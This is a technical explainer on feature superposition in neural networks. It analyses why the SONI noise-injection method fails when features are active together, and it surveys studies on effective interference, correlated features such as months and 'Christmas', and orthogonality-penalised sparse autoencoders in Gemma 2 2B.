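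Trained features are also not random. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, with each group orthogonal to the others. A target in such a group overlaps with only a few features, so only those need to be moved or dropped to clear its row of the Gram matrix. SONI's models had features of unequal importance, so their groups may have been less regular.

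This makes the small change in test error hard to interpret. If a model with hundreds of features dropped the target's one opposite partner, the average error would barely change. Geometrically, a large model has room to turn the partner instead, but a clear row in the Gram matrix doesn't show whether the model turned the partner or dropped it.

Other toy models do drop features when training includes disturbances. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on a mix of clean inputs and inputs altered to increase the error. These models dropped more features than ordinarily trained models did, and the dropped features tended to have more harmful interference. In a second experiment, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak. The models trained on altered inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even at two sparsity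 levels where ordinary training kept all 100.

The comparison with SONI is loose. Elimadi's inputs had between 10 and 22 active features on average, far more than SONI's sparse inputs. The paper also covers only a range of sparsity chosen because the effect appears there. The disturbances affected all features, and the models preferentially kept features that pointed in opposite directions, an arrangement that SONI penalises for its target. Still, the experiment shows that training can reduce overlap by dropping features, even when the model has many more dimensions than the pentagon.

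All of SONI's results come from one capstone project for a 14-week part-time course, which its developers posted on a forum with their code. They have not tried the method on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Separating the features is meant to make erasure and steering work better, but they have not tested whether either does after fine-tuning. They could run a simple version of this test on the toy model by erasing the target before and after SONI and comparing the reconstruction errors of all the other features, including any that the model has dropped.

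## Why does noise injection fail when several features are active together?

SONI's cosine compares the target direction with the whole activation, so it reliably measures a feature's overlap with the target only when that feature is active alone. When several features are active, their sum can point partly towards the target just because the target is one of them. SONI then adds noise even though there may be nothing to separate.

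SONI's developers varied the expected number of active features per input, a, in a model of fixed size. The method worked on sparse inputs, but above about one active feature per input, the target's vector collapsed and SONI no longer removed the overlap. They attribute both norm collapse and target drift to co-activation, though their summary of this sweep mentions only the collapse. They consider failure under co-activation the method's most critical limitation.

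### How often the target has company

Suppose the n features are independent and each is active on a share a/n of inputs. When the target is active, each of the other n − 1 features is absent with probability 1 − a/n. The chance that at least one of them is present is therefore

P(company) = 1 − (1 − a/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which tends to 1 − e⁻ᵃ as n grows.

| Expected active features (a) | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 400 |
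|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 18.5% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| 1 | 59.0% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

The number of features hardly matters, so the developers treat a sweep at one size as a guide to larger models. Very small models are an exception, because the developers report that superposition disappears in them before co-activation can cause the failure. With five features, for example, a = 1 means that each feature is active on 20% of inputs.

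These chances are higher than the fraction of all inputs that have two or more active features, which is only about 26% at a = 1. This is because inputs with more active features contribute more to the total, so any given active feature is more likely to come from one of them.

The formula applies to the other features too. Each is active alone on a share e⁻ᵃ of the inputs where it appears, and SONI's cosine reliably equals that feature's own overlap with the target only on those inputs. This share falls from 90% at a = 0.1 to 37% at a = 1 and 14% at a = 2. As more features are active together, the target gets more noise that it shouldn't get, and the signal for which way to turn the other features gets poorer.

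Elhage and colleagues found small, mutually orthogonal groups of features in trained toy models. These groups limit interference when many features are active, but they don't help SONI, because its cosine depends on every active feature, including those orthogonal to the target.

### A pair that needs no separating

The developers don't give a worked example of the failure, but two features are enough to show how it can happen. Let the target be Wₜ = (1, 0) and the other feature be W₂ = (0, 1). They are already orthogonal, so SONI should leave them alone. If both are active at full strength, then

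h = (1, 1) and c = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

This cosine is far from zero, so SONI adds noise. By the earlier formula, the gradient of the cosine is

∂c/∂h ≈ (0.35, −0.35).

Since h is the sum of Wₜ and W₂, the same gradient applies to both vectors. If f is rising at 0.71, a smaller cosine means less noise, so a small step through f moves each vector by some amount d to the left and by the same amount up:

Wₜ → (1 − d, d)

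W₂ → (−d, 1 + d)

The target has become shorter and turned away from its original direction, which matches the two reported failures. With d = 0.1, its length is 0.91 and it has turned by about 6 degrees. The other feature has become longer, and its cosine with the original target direction has gone from 0 to −0.09. Because both vectors turned the same way, the cosine between them is still only 0.02, so someone who checked only that cosine would miss the failures.

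When a feature is active alone, this part of the gradient only turns its vector. When two orthogonal features are active at equal strength, the gradient part is still at right angles to h, but h no longer points along either feature, so the push shortens the target vector as much as it turns it. For k such features, the ratio of shortening to turning is √(k − 1), which is 2 for five features and about 4.4 for twenty.

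The noise also disturbs the target's output, and shortening Wₜ reduces this disturbance. With α = 0, equal importances and both outputs in the ReLU's linear range, this effect triples the shortening, so the target moves to (1 − 3d, d). The other feature moves as before.

The noise on this input would stop if the sum were orthogonal to v, but W₂ would then need a component of −1 along v to cancel the target. For example, W₂ could move to (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with the target. The noise would also stop if W₂ pointed almost the same way as the target, because the sum would then do so too. Both arrangements create the overlap that SONI is supposed to remove. The only other option is for the target itself to shrink or turn away from v.

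The direction of the push depends on the features' relative strengths. If the target is much stronger than its companion, c can lie above the peak q, where f is falling. The push through f then reverses and turns the companion towards the target. If q were 0.9, this would happen when the companion had less than about half the target's strength.

### Why the target suffers most

In the earlier derivation, the average extra loss from the noise was s² f(c)² Σ Iᵢ(Wᵢ · v)². This formula also shows why the target feature is so vulnerable when other features are active with it.

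Suppose k orthogonal features of length 1 are active at equal strength, and only one of them has a component u along v. The cosine is then u/√k. While f is rising and α = 0, f(c) = c/q, so that feature's own output adds

s² u⁴/(k q²)

to the loss, with an importance of 1. For a feature that overlaps with the target by 0.3, u is 0.3. For the target itself, u is 1. The push to reduce a component grows roughly with its cube, so the noise shrinks the target about 30 to 40 times as strongly as it turns the overlapping feature.

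When the target is active alone, the cosine is 1, and the gap in f there prevents this. An equally strong companion moves the cosine outside the gap. More noise wouldn't help, because it would increase both pushes by the same factor.

The reconstruction error still counteracts the shortening, so how much the target shrinks depends on how often other features are active with it. In the five-feature model at p = 0.05, at least one other feature is active on 18.5% of the inputs where the target is active. This may contribute to the shortening that the developers saw as they raised the noise scale. At a = 2, most of the inputs that train the model to represent the target are noisy.

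This doesn't predict a collapse at exactly a = 1, because the threshold should also depend on the noise scale, the importance of the target and the space that other features need. Two orthogonal features also don't explain a complete collapse, because as the target shrinks, it contributes less to the activation, so the cosine falls and the noise weakens. For the target to collapse completely, other features probably have to take over its space or keep the cosine away from zero.

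When several features are active together, a model can also drop some of them without any noise, because the interference raises the loss too much. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation at such low values of a. Elimadi's toy models, which were rather different, kept every feature when at most about two were active on average, even when training included altered inputs. A better control would be to fine-tune SONI's own models without noise at each value of a and see whether they keep the target.

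### Are language models too crowded for SONI?

Several features can be active on a single token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, suggest that the activation for "Canada" might combine "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If an average of four features were active per token, and features were independent, at least one other feature would be active on 98% of the inputs where the target feature was active.

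Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) typically use many dictionary entries on each token. The SAE in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses 20 of its 65,536 entries on each token in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. If those entries were features that activated independently of one another, a feature would be active alone about once in every 500 million times it appeared.

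But 20 is a setting the researchers chose, not a measurement of how many features the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this setting has a correct value and is too low in most SAEs. They first tested the idea on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to five active entries reached a squared error of 2.73 by mixing correlated features together, while an SAE with the true feature directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an SAE uses the right number of entries.

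Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average size of the cosine between dictionary directions. It was lowest when the SAE used the true number of active features, because at other numbers the SAE mixed features, which made its directions more alike. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, another small language model, these cosines rose sharply when the SAE used fewer than about 200 entries per token. Classifiers limited to a few SAE entries also worked best when the SAE used about 200 per token. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

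The estimate of 200 active features per input is rough. In one layer of Gemma, the cosine curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers suspect that one setting can be too low for some entries and too high for others. SAE entries may also not match the model's own features. But SONI began to fail at about one active feature per input, so the estimate would have to be more than a hundred times too high for language models to be in the range where SONI worked.

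Noise injection fails in this case even though each feature is rare. Two hundred active entries are only 0.6% of the 32,768 in these SAEs, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that this kind of sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs. For example, if the target is active with 19 other features of equal strength, and each overlaps with it by 0.03 with a random sign, together they typically change its reading by about 0.13. SONI's cosine still falls from 1 to about 0.22, and would do so even if all the overlaps were zero.

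The SONI developers leave open whether language models have the kind of co-activation that makes the method fail. Relative strength is probably important. If the other active features are orthogonal to the target, the cosine is

c = xₜ/√(xₜ² + R²),

where xₜ is the strength of the target, whose vector has length 1, and R is the length of the sum of the others. If the target dominates, c is close to 1 and SONI adds little noise or none. If the target is faint, c is close to 0 and the noise is again small. The most harmful cases lie in between.

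*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) similarly distinguishes features that are often active together but weakly from features that are rarely active together but strongly. The number of active features doesn't capture this difference. If a target feature has 199 companions, all orthogonal and each at 2% of its strength, the cosine between the target and the sum of all 200 features is 0.96. If the companions are as strong as the target, the cosine is 0.07.

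The noise on each input would then be weak, but so would the useful signal. A feature that overlaps with the target by 0.3 gives a cosine of 0.3 when active alone, but only 0.02 when active with 199 equally strong features orthogonal to the target. Adding more noise would strengthen both the useful signal and the damage.

Features in text also aren't independent. A "mentions December" feature is usually active with features for nouns, dates and the language of the text, so other features could be active almost every time it is, regardless of the average number of active features. Ordinary training already tends to push the directions of features that are often active together towards right angles, so SONI may often disturb the pairs that least need separating.

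Language models are probably well inside the range where the original version of SONI fails. The developers have not tested this, and the toy model's threshold of one may not carry over exactly to a network with separate reading and writing weights. But a test on a language model would be more likely to succeed with a version that first dealt with co-activation.

### Possible repairs

SONI's developers haven't tested a repair for this failure, and no one appears to have published a test of the changes below. But the toy model shows what each change should fix.

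The simplest change is to add noise only when the target is inactive. In the two-feature example, the joint input would then get no noise, and neither vector would move. With hundreds of features, this would exclude very little data, since at n = 400 and a = 1 the target is active on only 0.25% of inputs.

It would also make the drop in noise above q unnecessary. Without that drop, f could keep rising until the cosine reaches 1, and a feature very close to the target would no longer be pulled closer.

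A second option is to subtract the target's contribution before measuring the angle. In the toy model, this means calculating the cosine from h − xₜWₜ. In the example, this leaves (0, 1), which is orthogonal to v, so SONI adds no noise. Subtracting everything that lies along v would be a mistake, because the remainder would always be orthogonal to v and SONI would never add noise.

The table shows the cosine that each version would use. All the features have length 1 and are at full strength. Feature A overlaps with the target by 0.31 and feature B by −0.31, while feature C is orthogonal to it. A and B overlap with each other only through their components along v.

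| Active features | Original SONI | Noise only when the target is inactive | Target subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and C | 0.71 | no noise | 0 |
| Target and A | 0.81 | no noise | 0.31 |
| A alone | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction protects the target less well. When the target and A are both active, subtraction correctly finds the overlap of 0.31, but SONI then adds noise along v while the model reads the target. If both outputs are in the linear range and equally important, the target's output accounts for 91% of the extra loss, so most of the pressure would still act on the target's length.

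Turning the noise off when the target is active avoids this, but if A is active only when the target is, A never receives noise and its direction never has to change. Subtraction does give some training signal for such pairs. One could combine the two methods by using subtraction only for features that are rarely active without the target, though the target would then need some other protection against shrinking.

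The last row of the table shows a problem that neither change fixes. A and B both overlap with the target, but their components along v cancel, so SONI adds no noise. More often, the other active features only reduce the cosine, without cancelling it. These features can also turn the wrong way, because a push through f applies to all active features, including those that don't overlap with the target. A feature that is active with many different features should still tend to turn the right way on average, but more slowly and less reliably.

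Treating f(c) as a constant during gradient descent would remove this misdirected push. The toy model's features would still turn, each according to its own overlap. Protecting the target would also require turning off the noise when the target is active, since the disturbance to its reading accounts for two thirds of the shortening in the two-feature example.

Freezing the target vector would prevent norm collapse and target drift, but C would still move to (−d, 1 + d) and start to overlap with the target. Freezing the vector is also hard outside the toy model, because a feature direction in a language model depends on many weights shared with other features.

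The first two repairs require knowing when the target is active, and subtraction also requires knowing how strongly. The toy model provides both. In a language model, one could use labelled examples or a threshold on the reading along v. The threshold is risky because a feature that overlaps heavily with the target can raise the reading even when the target is absent. SONI would then turn off the noise for the features that most need to move. Labels avoid this error, but they usually show only whether the concept is present, not how strongly the network represents it.

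A simple first test would be to repeat the developers' sweep with the noise turned off whenever the target is active. If the target kept its length above a = 1 but the overlaps remained, noise on the target's own inputs would explain the collapse, and the remaining overlaps would probably be due to cancellation or dilution. SONI would then need the overlap of each active feature separately, which requires knowing all their directions. With those directions known, one could penalise the overlaps directly and leave out the noise.

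## When does overlap between features active together do harm?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the angle between two features is a poor guide to how much they interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams argue that overlap matters only to the extent that both features are active on the same inputs. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features that tend to occur together can make them easier to read. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalize overlap directly to make an SAE's directions almost orthogonal. This approach is based on the assumption that overlap itself should be removed.

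### Effective interference

When features i and j are both active, an SAE's reconstruction of the activation contains the sum zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ. Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The squared length of this sum is

zᵢ² + zⱼ² + 2(dᵢ · dⱼ)zᵢzⱼ.

The first two terms are what each feature would contribute alone. The last term comes from their overlap, and it is zero whenever either feature is absent. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference of a pair as the average of (dᵢ · dⱼ)zᵢzⱼ over all inputs, which is the product of three numbers:

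effective interference = overlap × co-activation frequency × conditional magnitude.

The co-activation frequency is the share of inputs on which both features are active. The conditional magnitude is the average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs. Very different pairs can have the same product:

| | Overlap | Co-activation frequency | Conditional magnitude | Effective interference | Share of one reading lost by erasing the other |
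|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, strong pair | 0.5 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.002 | 25% |
| Frequent, weak pair | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.25% |

If both features of the rare pair have strength 2, each adds 1 to the other's reading, half of that feature's own strength. This happens on one input in a thousand. In the frequent pair, where both strengths are 1, each feature adds only 0.05 to the other's reading, but on one input in 25. Costa and Tolooshams therefore look at the three numbers separately as well as at their product.

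### Edits can do harm without co-activation

Effective interference describes how features combine on ordinary inputs. Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't measure how a pair of features affects the network's behaviour, and it can be especially misleading about edits.

The last column of the table shows why. The loss from erasure depends only on the squared overlap and occurs even on inputs where the erased feature is absent. The two pairs have the same effective interference, but erasure does a hundred times as much damage in the rare pair.

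Steering has a similar problem, because it can create combinations of features that hardly ever occur in the training data. In the pentagon, steering towards feature 1 goes wrong when feature 3 is active, but the two are active together on only 0.25% of ordinary inputs at p = 0.05.

Overlap between features that never occur together is harmless in ordinary use, but it can still make erasure or steering go wrong. If an editor erases the target feature only on inputs where it is active, the edit can damage other features only on those inputs, so co-activation matters again.

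### Why ordinary training separates co-active features

Costa and Tolooshams also show that training an SAE only to reconstruct its input can push the directions of features that are active together towards right angles. Their result applies to an SAE with tied weights, directions of length 1 and no bias. This SAE computes the activation of feature i as zᵢ = dᵢ · x, where dᵢ is the feature's direction, and adds up zᵢdᵢ over the active features to get the reconstruction x̂.

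Suppose two features have an overlap of 0.3 and the input is x = dᵢ + dⱼ. Each reading should be 1, but each direction also picks up 0.3 from the other feature, so both readings are 1.3. The reconstruction is 1.3x, which is 30% too large, and the squared error is 0.09 × ‖x‖² ≈ 0.23. With an overlap of −0.3, both readings would be 0.7 and the reconstruction would be 30% too small. The error is zero only when the directions are orthogonal.

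Costa and Tolooshams calculate how much one step of gradient descent changes the overlap ρ. After a step of size η, with both vectors rescaled to length 1, the change is

Δρ = −2ηρ‖zᵢdᵢ − zⱼdⱼ‖² + terms of order η².

The squared distance is never negative, so the main term moves ρ towards zero. In the example, a step of size 0.01 lowers the overlap from 0.300 to about 0.286. The main term is zero if the features are already orthogonal or make identical contributions to the reconstruction.

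This result covers only a single input with exactly two active features, and a step small enough to keep the same two active. Inputs with other active features can rotate the two differently, so the result doesn't prove that they end training orthogonal. With more than two active features, perfectly reconstructing one input doesn't require them all to be orthogonal. Orthogonality follows only if the SAE perfectly reconstructs inputs with enough different combinations of feature strengths.

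Noise injection disturbs even orthogonal pairs on these inputs, whereas the reconstruction gradient depends on the actual overlap and so leaves them alone. But the gradient cannot be aimed at one target. It acts on every overlapping pair, and most often on pairs that are frequently active together. It has little effect on pairs that rarely occur together, although their overlap can still cause damage when someone edits one of the two features.

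Ordinary training can also separate some features from the rest when a network has a particular use for them. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the toy model. This is the part of a transformer that sets how much one token draws on another. Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs. When a head was trained to respond when the first token contained one particular feature and the second contained another, those two features became orthogonal to all the rest, which moved into the other eight dimensions. The same kind of separation appeared in a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head used 40 of the features.

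No term in the loss penalised overlap directly. Franco and colleagues suggest that the features separated because separation lowered the reconstruction error, and they prove a version of this claim for a model with fixed attention weights. Their result comes from a toy model, but it suggests that a network may already separate the features that its later layers use most.

### How overlap can remain without causing errors

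The push towards a right angle depends heavily on the SAE's restrictions. In the example with an overlap of 0.3, suppose the encoder (the part that reads the features) can scale its readings. When both features are active, multiplying each reading by 1/1.3, or about 0.77, brings it back to 1, so the reconstruction is exact even though the overlap is still 0.3. But when only one feature is active, its reading comes out at 0.77.

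A bias of −0.3 would also correct both readings on this input. In general, a bias can cancel only the average interference, so errors remain when the strengths vary.

An encoder with its own directions can do better by reading feature i along a vector w that satisfies w · dᵢ = 1 and w · dⱼ = 0. In the example, w = (dᵢ − 0.3dⱼ)/0.91. This gives the correct reading whether feature i is active alone or with feature j. But the best w depends on which other features are active, so an encoder that uses one vector per feature cannot have the best vector for every combination.

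The harm from overlap therefore depends on how the network reads its features. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results with a similar implication. If a single linear map must recover every combination of active features, the number of dimensions it needs grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. For a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation, the number of dimensions grows only about in proportion to the number of active features.

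The example also shows that the sign of effective interference isn't enough to tell whether the interference helps, since it is positive both when the reconstruction is 30% too large and when scaling has made the reconstruction exact. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative values destructive, but these names refer only to whether the overlap makes the reconstruction longer or shorter on average.

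### Sparse autoencoders on a language model

Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions with SAEs trained on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had a dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and used about 40 directions per token. They compared four common SAE designs, testing each with tied weights, with an added bias or scale, and with a separate encoder.

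In SAEs with tied weights and no bias or scale, the average squared overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. The pairs that were most often and most strongly active together mostly ended up near right angles. The two-feature result predicts this, although these SAEs had many more active features and used a more complicated form of gradient descent.

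The rise in overall overlap is not very surprising. The dictionaries began as random directions, which in 768 dimensions have a mean squared overlap of about 0.0013. The minimum possible for this many directions, the Welch bound, is 0.0012, so the average could hardly fall, and most of the structure an SAE could learn would raise it. Most pairs are also rarely active together. With 40 of 16,384 entries active on each token, an average pair is active together on about six tokens in a million. The dictionary's overall overlap is therefore a poor measure of interference on ordinary text.

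When Costa and Tolooshams allowed a bias, a scale or a separate encoder, some feature pairs that were often active together kept a positive overlap. SAEs with separate encoders had the most constructive interference. The positive and negative interactions totalled roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length before cancellation and about 15–25% after. These SAEs did not suppress overlap, but their encoders mostly kept it from disturbing the readings.

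The less restricted SAEs also reconstructed the activations better. In one design, the tied version left 11.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.6% after adding a bias and 8.3% with a separate encoder. The less restricted SAEs also had more parameters, so this doesn't show that the remaining overlap caused the improvement.

All these measurements concern SAE features, whose relation to the language model's true features is unknown. An SAE that splits or merges features will change the overlaps and co-activation frequencies. The language model was also frozen, so the experiment shows how an SAE arranges its dictionary, not how a language model arranges its features during training.

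When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the overall patterns stayed the same, but the individual directions in the dictionaries changed. The share of directions that matched one from another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9 ranged from 3% in the least consistent design to about a quarter in the most consistent. A large effective interference between two particular SAE features may therefore not reappear if someone retrains the SAE.

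### When correlated features help each other

Prieto and colleagues trained the tied-weight autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* on Wikipedia text to study realistic patterns with known features. They represented each passage as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in it. This is called a bag-of-words representation because it ignores word order. Each word is a known feature, and most passages contain many of them.

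"December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passages. If their directions overlap positively, "December" raises the reading of "Christmas". When a passage contains both words, this brings the reading closer to its correct value of 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that "Christmas" contributes 0.6 to its own reading, that related words together contribute 0.4, and that the bias is −0.4:

| Words in the passage | Reading of "Christmas" |
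|---|---|
| "Christmas" alone | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| "Christmas" and related words | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Related words without "Christmas" | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |

The bias prevents the related words from producing a false "Christmas", but it also weakens the reading when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. In Prieto and colleagues' trained model, the reconstructed value of "Christmas" was 0.2 when it was the only active word. On 81% of the validation passages containing "Christmas", the other words brought the value closer to 1.

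Rarer words depended even more on the other words present. The model explained over half of the variance in "Beatles" and the band members' surnames when other words were present, but almost none when each word appeared alone. For "Beatles" too, the other words helped on 81% of the passages containing it.

The "Christmas" result is stronger evidence of a benefit than a positive effective interference, because the researchers compared the reconstruction with and without the other words. It also shows that overlap isn't always noise, at least within a single layer of an autoencoder, which conflicts with a common view. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability series from the AI company Anthropic, describes the connections that overlap creates between features in different layers as essentially noise that raises the loss or at least doesn't reduce it. That may be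 true of features that are unrelated in the data.

### Why limited space and weight decay favour overlap

Overlap can help when two words always appear together. If their directions are orthogonal, each needs a squared length of 1, so the total is 2. If both use the same direction, a squared length of 0.5 is enough for each, because each reading gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other. The total drops to 1, and the pair needs one dimension instead of two.

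Weight decay is a common training method that pushes weights towards zero, usually in proportion to their size, so it favours the shared direction. Prieto and colleagues extend this argument to many features. If 10,000 words are nearly independent, each must supply most of its own reading, so the total squared length is about 10,000. But if the words occur in patterns that fit into 200 dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct them by projecting onto those dimensions, with a total squared length of only 200. The average word then supplies 2% of its own reading, and the other active words supply the rest.

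Because patterns in real text don't fit perfectly into so few dimensions, some interference is still harmful. The ReLU and negative bias remove part of it. The same model can therefore use overlap to support some readings while filtering it out of others.

The experiments are consistent with this account. With 200 dimensions, the vectors of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but became clearer again when the researchers added weight decay. They saw similar clusters in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had already appeared in a text. This transformer is much simpler than a language model that predicts the next word, so the result doesn't establish how large models arrange their features.

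### How the months form a circle

Correlations can also produce more complicated shapes. In the Wikipedia data, January appears with February and December more often than with August, so the months' correlations follow the calendar. When Prieto and colleagues plotted the months along the two directions in which they varied most, the months formed a circle, both in the original data and in the autoencoder's weights.

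In a simplified case, the directions of the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring months are then 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87, and months six apart point in opposite directions. January therefore raises the reading of February and lowers that of July, much as the correlations in the text would suggest. If all twelve months appear in one passage, their directions add up to zero. This may explain why Prieto and colleagues found that interference from the full set of months almost cancelled in the reading of "Christmas".

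The real vectors used more than two dimensions. No two months' vectors were orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovered 98% of the variance in which months were present. A decoder trained to use the correlations can read such features accurately even though they overlap.

These shapes depend on how much space the model has. In artificial data with 12 features correlated in a circle, the ReLU autoencoder kept the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all orthogonal. In the text model, the months became nearly orthogonal at a size where the less common Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. A large network may therefore already separate some common features, even if they are strongly correlated.

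Features can also form a circle or other ordered shape because that shape is useful for the network's calculation. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to predict which of two American cities lies further north, south, east or west. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations for the network to copy. It still arranged the cities like a map, because their coordinates were useful for the task. Removing the directions that held the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only those directions left it at 93%. In this case, changing the angles between features could damage the calculation.

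### What it would cost to separate a correlated target

Neither study fine-tuned a network to separate one chosen target, so the drawbacks below are inferences from their results. The first is a weaker reading of the target itself. In the illustrative "Christmas" example, removing the overlaps without changing anything else would lower the reading in a typical context from 0.6 to 0.2. Fine-tuning could bring it back to 0.6, in every context, by raising the bias to zero, because there would be no interference left for a negative bias to filter out. To bring the reading to 1, fine-tuning would have to make the vector longer, which weight decay discourages.

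The words that usually appear with the target would also lose support. In a tied-weight model, the overlap works in both directions, so "December" would no longer get any support from "Christmas". The average harm across all the other words could still be tiny. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, reserving one dimension raises the Welch bound for the rest by only about 0.5%. Most of the harm would be to the few words that usually appear with the target.

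Rare features may be the hardest to separate. The model can barely represent "Beatles" without the features active with it, so making its short vector orthogonal to theirs would leave almost nothing to read. Fine-tuning would first have to build a stronger representation. The same could be true of "bioweapons knowledge", a concept that the *SONI* post suggests separating, because it is probably rare in ordinary text and correlated with many other biology and weapons features.

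The loss might be smaller in a language model, because its later layers don't have to read a feature along the direction used to write it. Those layers could still use "December" as evidence for "Christmas" after fine-tuning made the two directions orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues did not test models with separate reading and writing weights.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference, a distinction that can help in choosing which overlaps to remove. Interference is incidental when unrelated features share dimensions only to save space. The paper's example is "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which rarely appear together. Separating such a pair should do little harm and make later edits safer. Interference is structural when features share dimensions because they are related, and separating them could destroy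 useful information.

The shape that features form doesn't by itself show whether the network uses the relationships between them. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a model might place the days of the week in a shared space because it needs to represent their order. But the months formed a circle in an autoencoder that had no use for calendar order beyond the correlations in its data. To find out whether a relationship matters, a researcher would have to change it and measure the effect on the network's performance.

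Separating pairs such as "Christmas" and "December" involves a trade-off. If their overlap is 0.4, erasing "Christmas" removes 16% of the reading of "December" wherever "December" appears. Separating them first would prevent this loss but might weaken both readings even if nothing is erased. The bag-of-words autoencoder would be a good place to measure this trade-off because its true features are known. One could separate "Christmas" from the other words and compare the reconstruction errors of its closest companions before and after the separation, both with "Christmas" left in place and with it erased.

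## Can an orthogonality penalty separate features in a language model?

An orthogonality penalty can reduce the overlap between an SAE's directions, and a language model can learn to work with the resulting SAE in place without getting worse at maths problems. In the main test, Miller and colleagues found that replacing one concept with another succeeded more often after this training, but the evidence that it disturbed other features less is mixed. The method separates all of an SAE's directions from each other, rather than one chosen target from the rest.

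Their paper has appeared under both of the titles mentioned earlier. The results below are from the latest version, *Superposition Without Interference?*.

### Building the penalised SAE into the model

Miller and colleagues started with an existing SAE, which has 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. They fine-tuned it on maths questions with the loss

‖x̂ − x‖/‖x‖ + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², summed over all pairs with i < j,

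where x is the activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first term is the relative reconstruction error. The second adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix DᵀD, counting each pair once. Because of the square, positive and negative overlaps cost the same, and a few large overlaps can outweigh many small ones. The penalty measures overlap only if the directions keep a fixed length, since shortening them also lowers their dot products.

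The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Miller and colleagues tried 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, training one SAE at each strength.

The dictionary has 2.1 billion pairs of directions, too many to compute at every step, so each step draws 1,024 directions at random and penalises only the 523,776 pairs among them. A given pair comes up about once in 4,100 steps. For randomly oriented directions of length 1, the sum over the sampled pairs is about 227, so the penalty adds about 0.02 to the loss at the strongest setting and 0.0002 at the weakest.

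Miller and colleagues then changed the language model itself. They inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, so the later layers receive only a sum of 20 dictionary directions plus a constant. They froze the directions, which stops further training from bringing the overlaps back, and then trained the model around the SAE to predict the next token on the same maths data.

This training used low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. At rank 128, adapting a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix takes about 590,000 trainable parameters instead of 5.3 million. The low-rank updates applied to the model's attention matrices, and the SAE's encoder was also trainable.

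The overlaps among active features fell each time the penalty increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, did not differ significantly between the four models. All four contain an SAE that passes on only 20 directions per token, so the comparison measures the penalty's effect on accuracy but not the effect of inserting the SAE.

The features also kept their meanings, as far as Miller and colleagues checked. Every feature they report had the same position in the dictionary at all four penalty strengths. Another language model matched a feature's description to the correct one of five text snippets 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between penalty strengths.

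Under the strongest penalty, the SAE also used only about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty. As in the toy models, separation may have come partly from dropping features. The geometric effect of dropping them is small here, though, because removing a third of the dictionary would lower the minimum possible root-mean-square cosine only from 0.0205 to 0.0203.

### What the theorem guarantees

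Miller and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage an edit can do. Suppose the true feature strengths are z, and the ideal output depends on them through scores Az, where A is a fixed matrix. The model stores the activation Dz and reads each feature along its own direction, which gives readings DᵀDz = Gz and scores AGz. An edit adds δ to the strength of feature j.

After the edit, the difference between the model's scores and the ideal ones is

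A(G − I)(z + δeⱼ),

where I is the identity matrix and eⱼ is a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If all directions have length 1, G − I contains only the overlaps. Column j lists feature j's overlaps with every other feature, so the edit's squared spill-over is δ² times the sum of their squares.

Turning scores into probabilities at least halves the distance between two sets of scores. Combining this with the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, ‖A‖, gives a bound on the squared error in the output probabilities, averaged over all the features one might edit:

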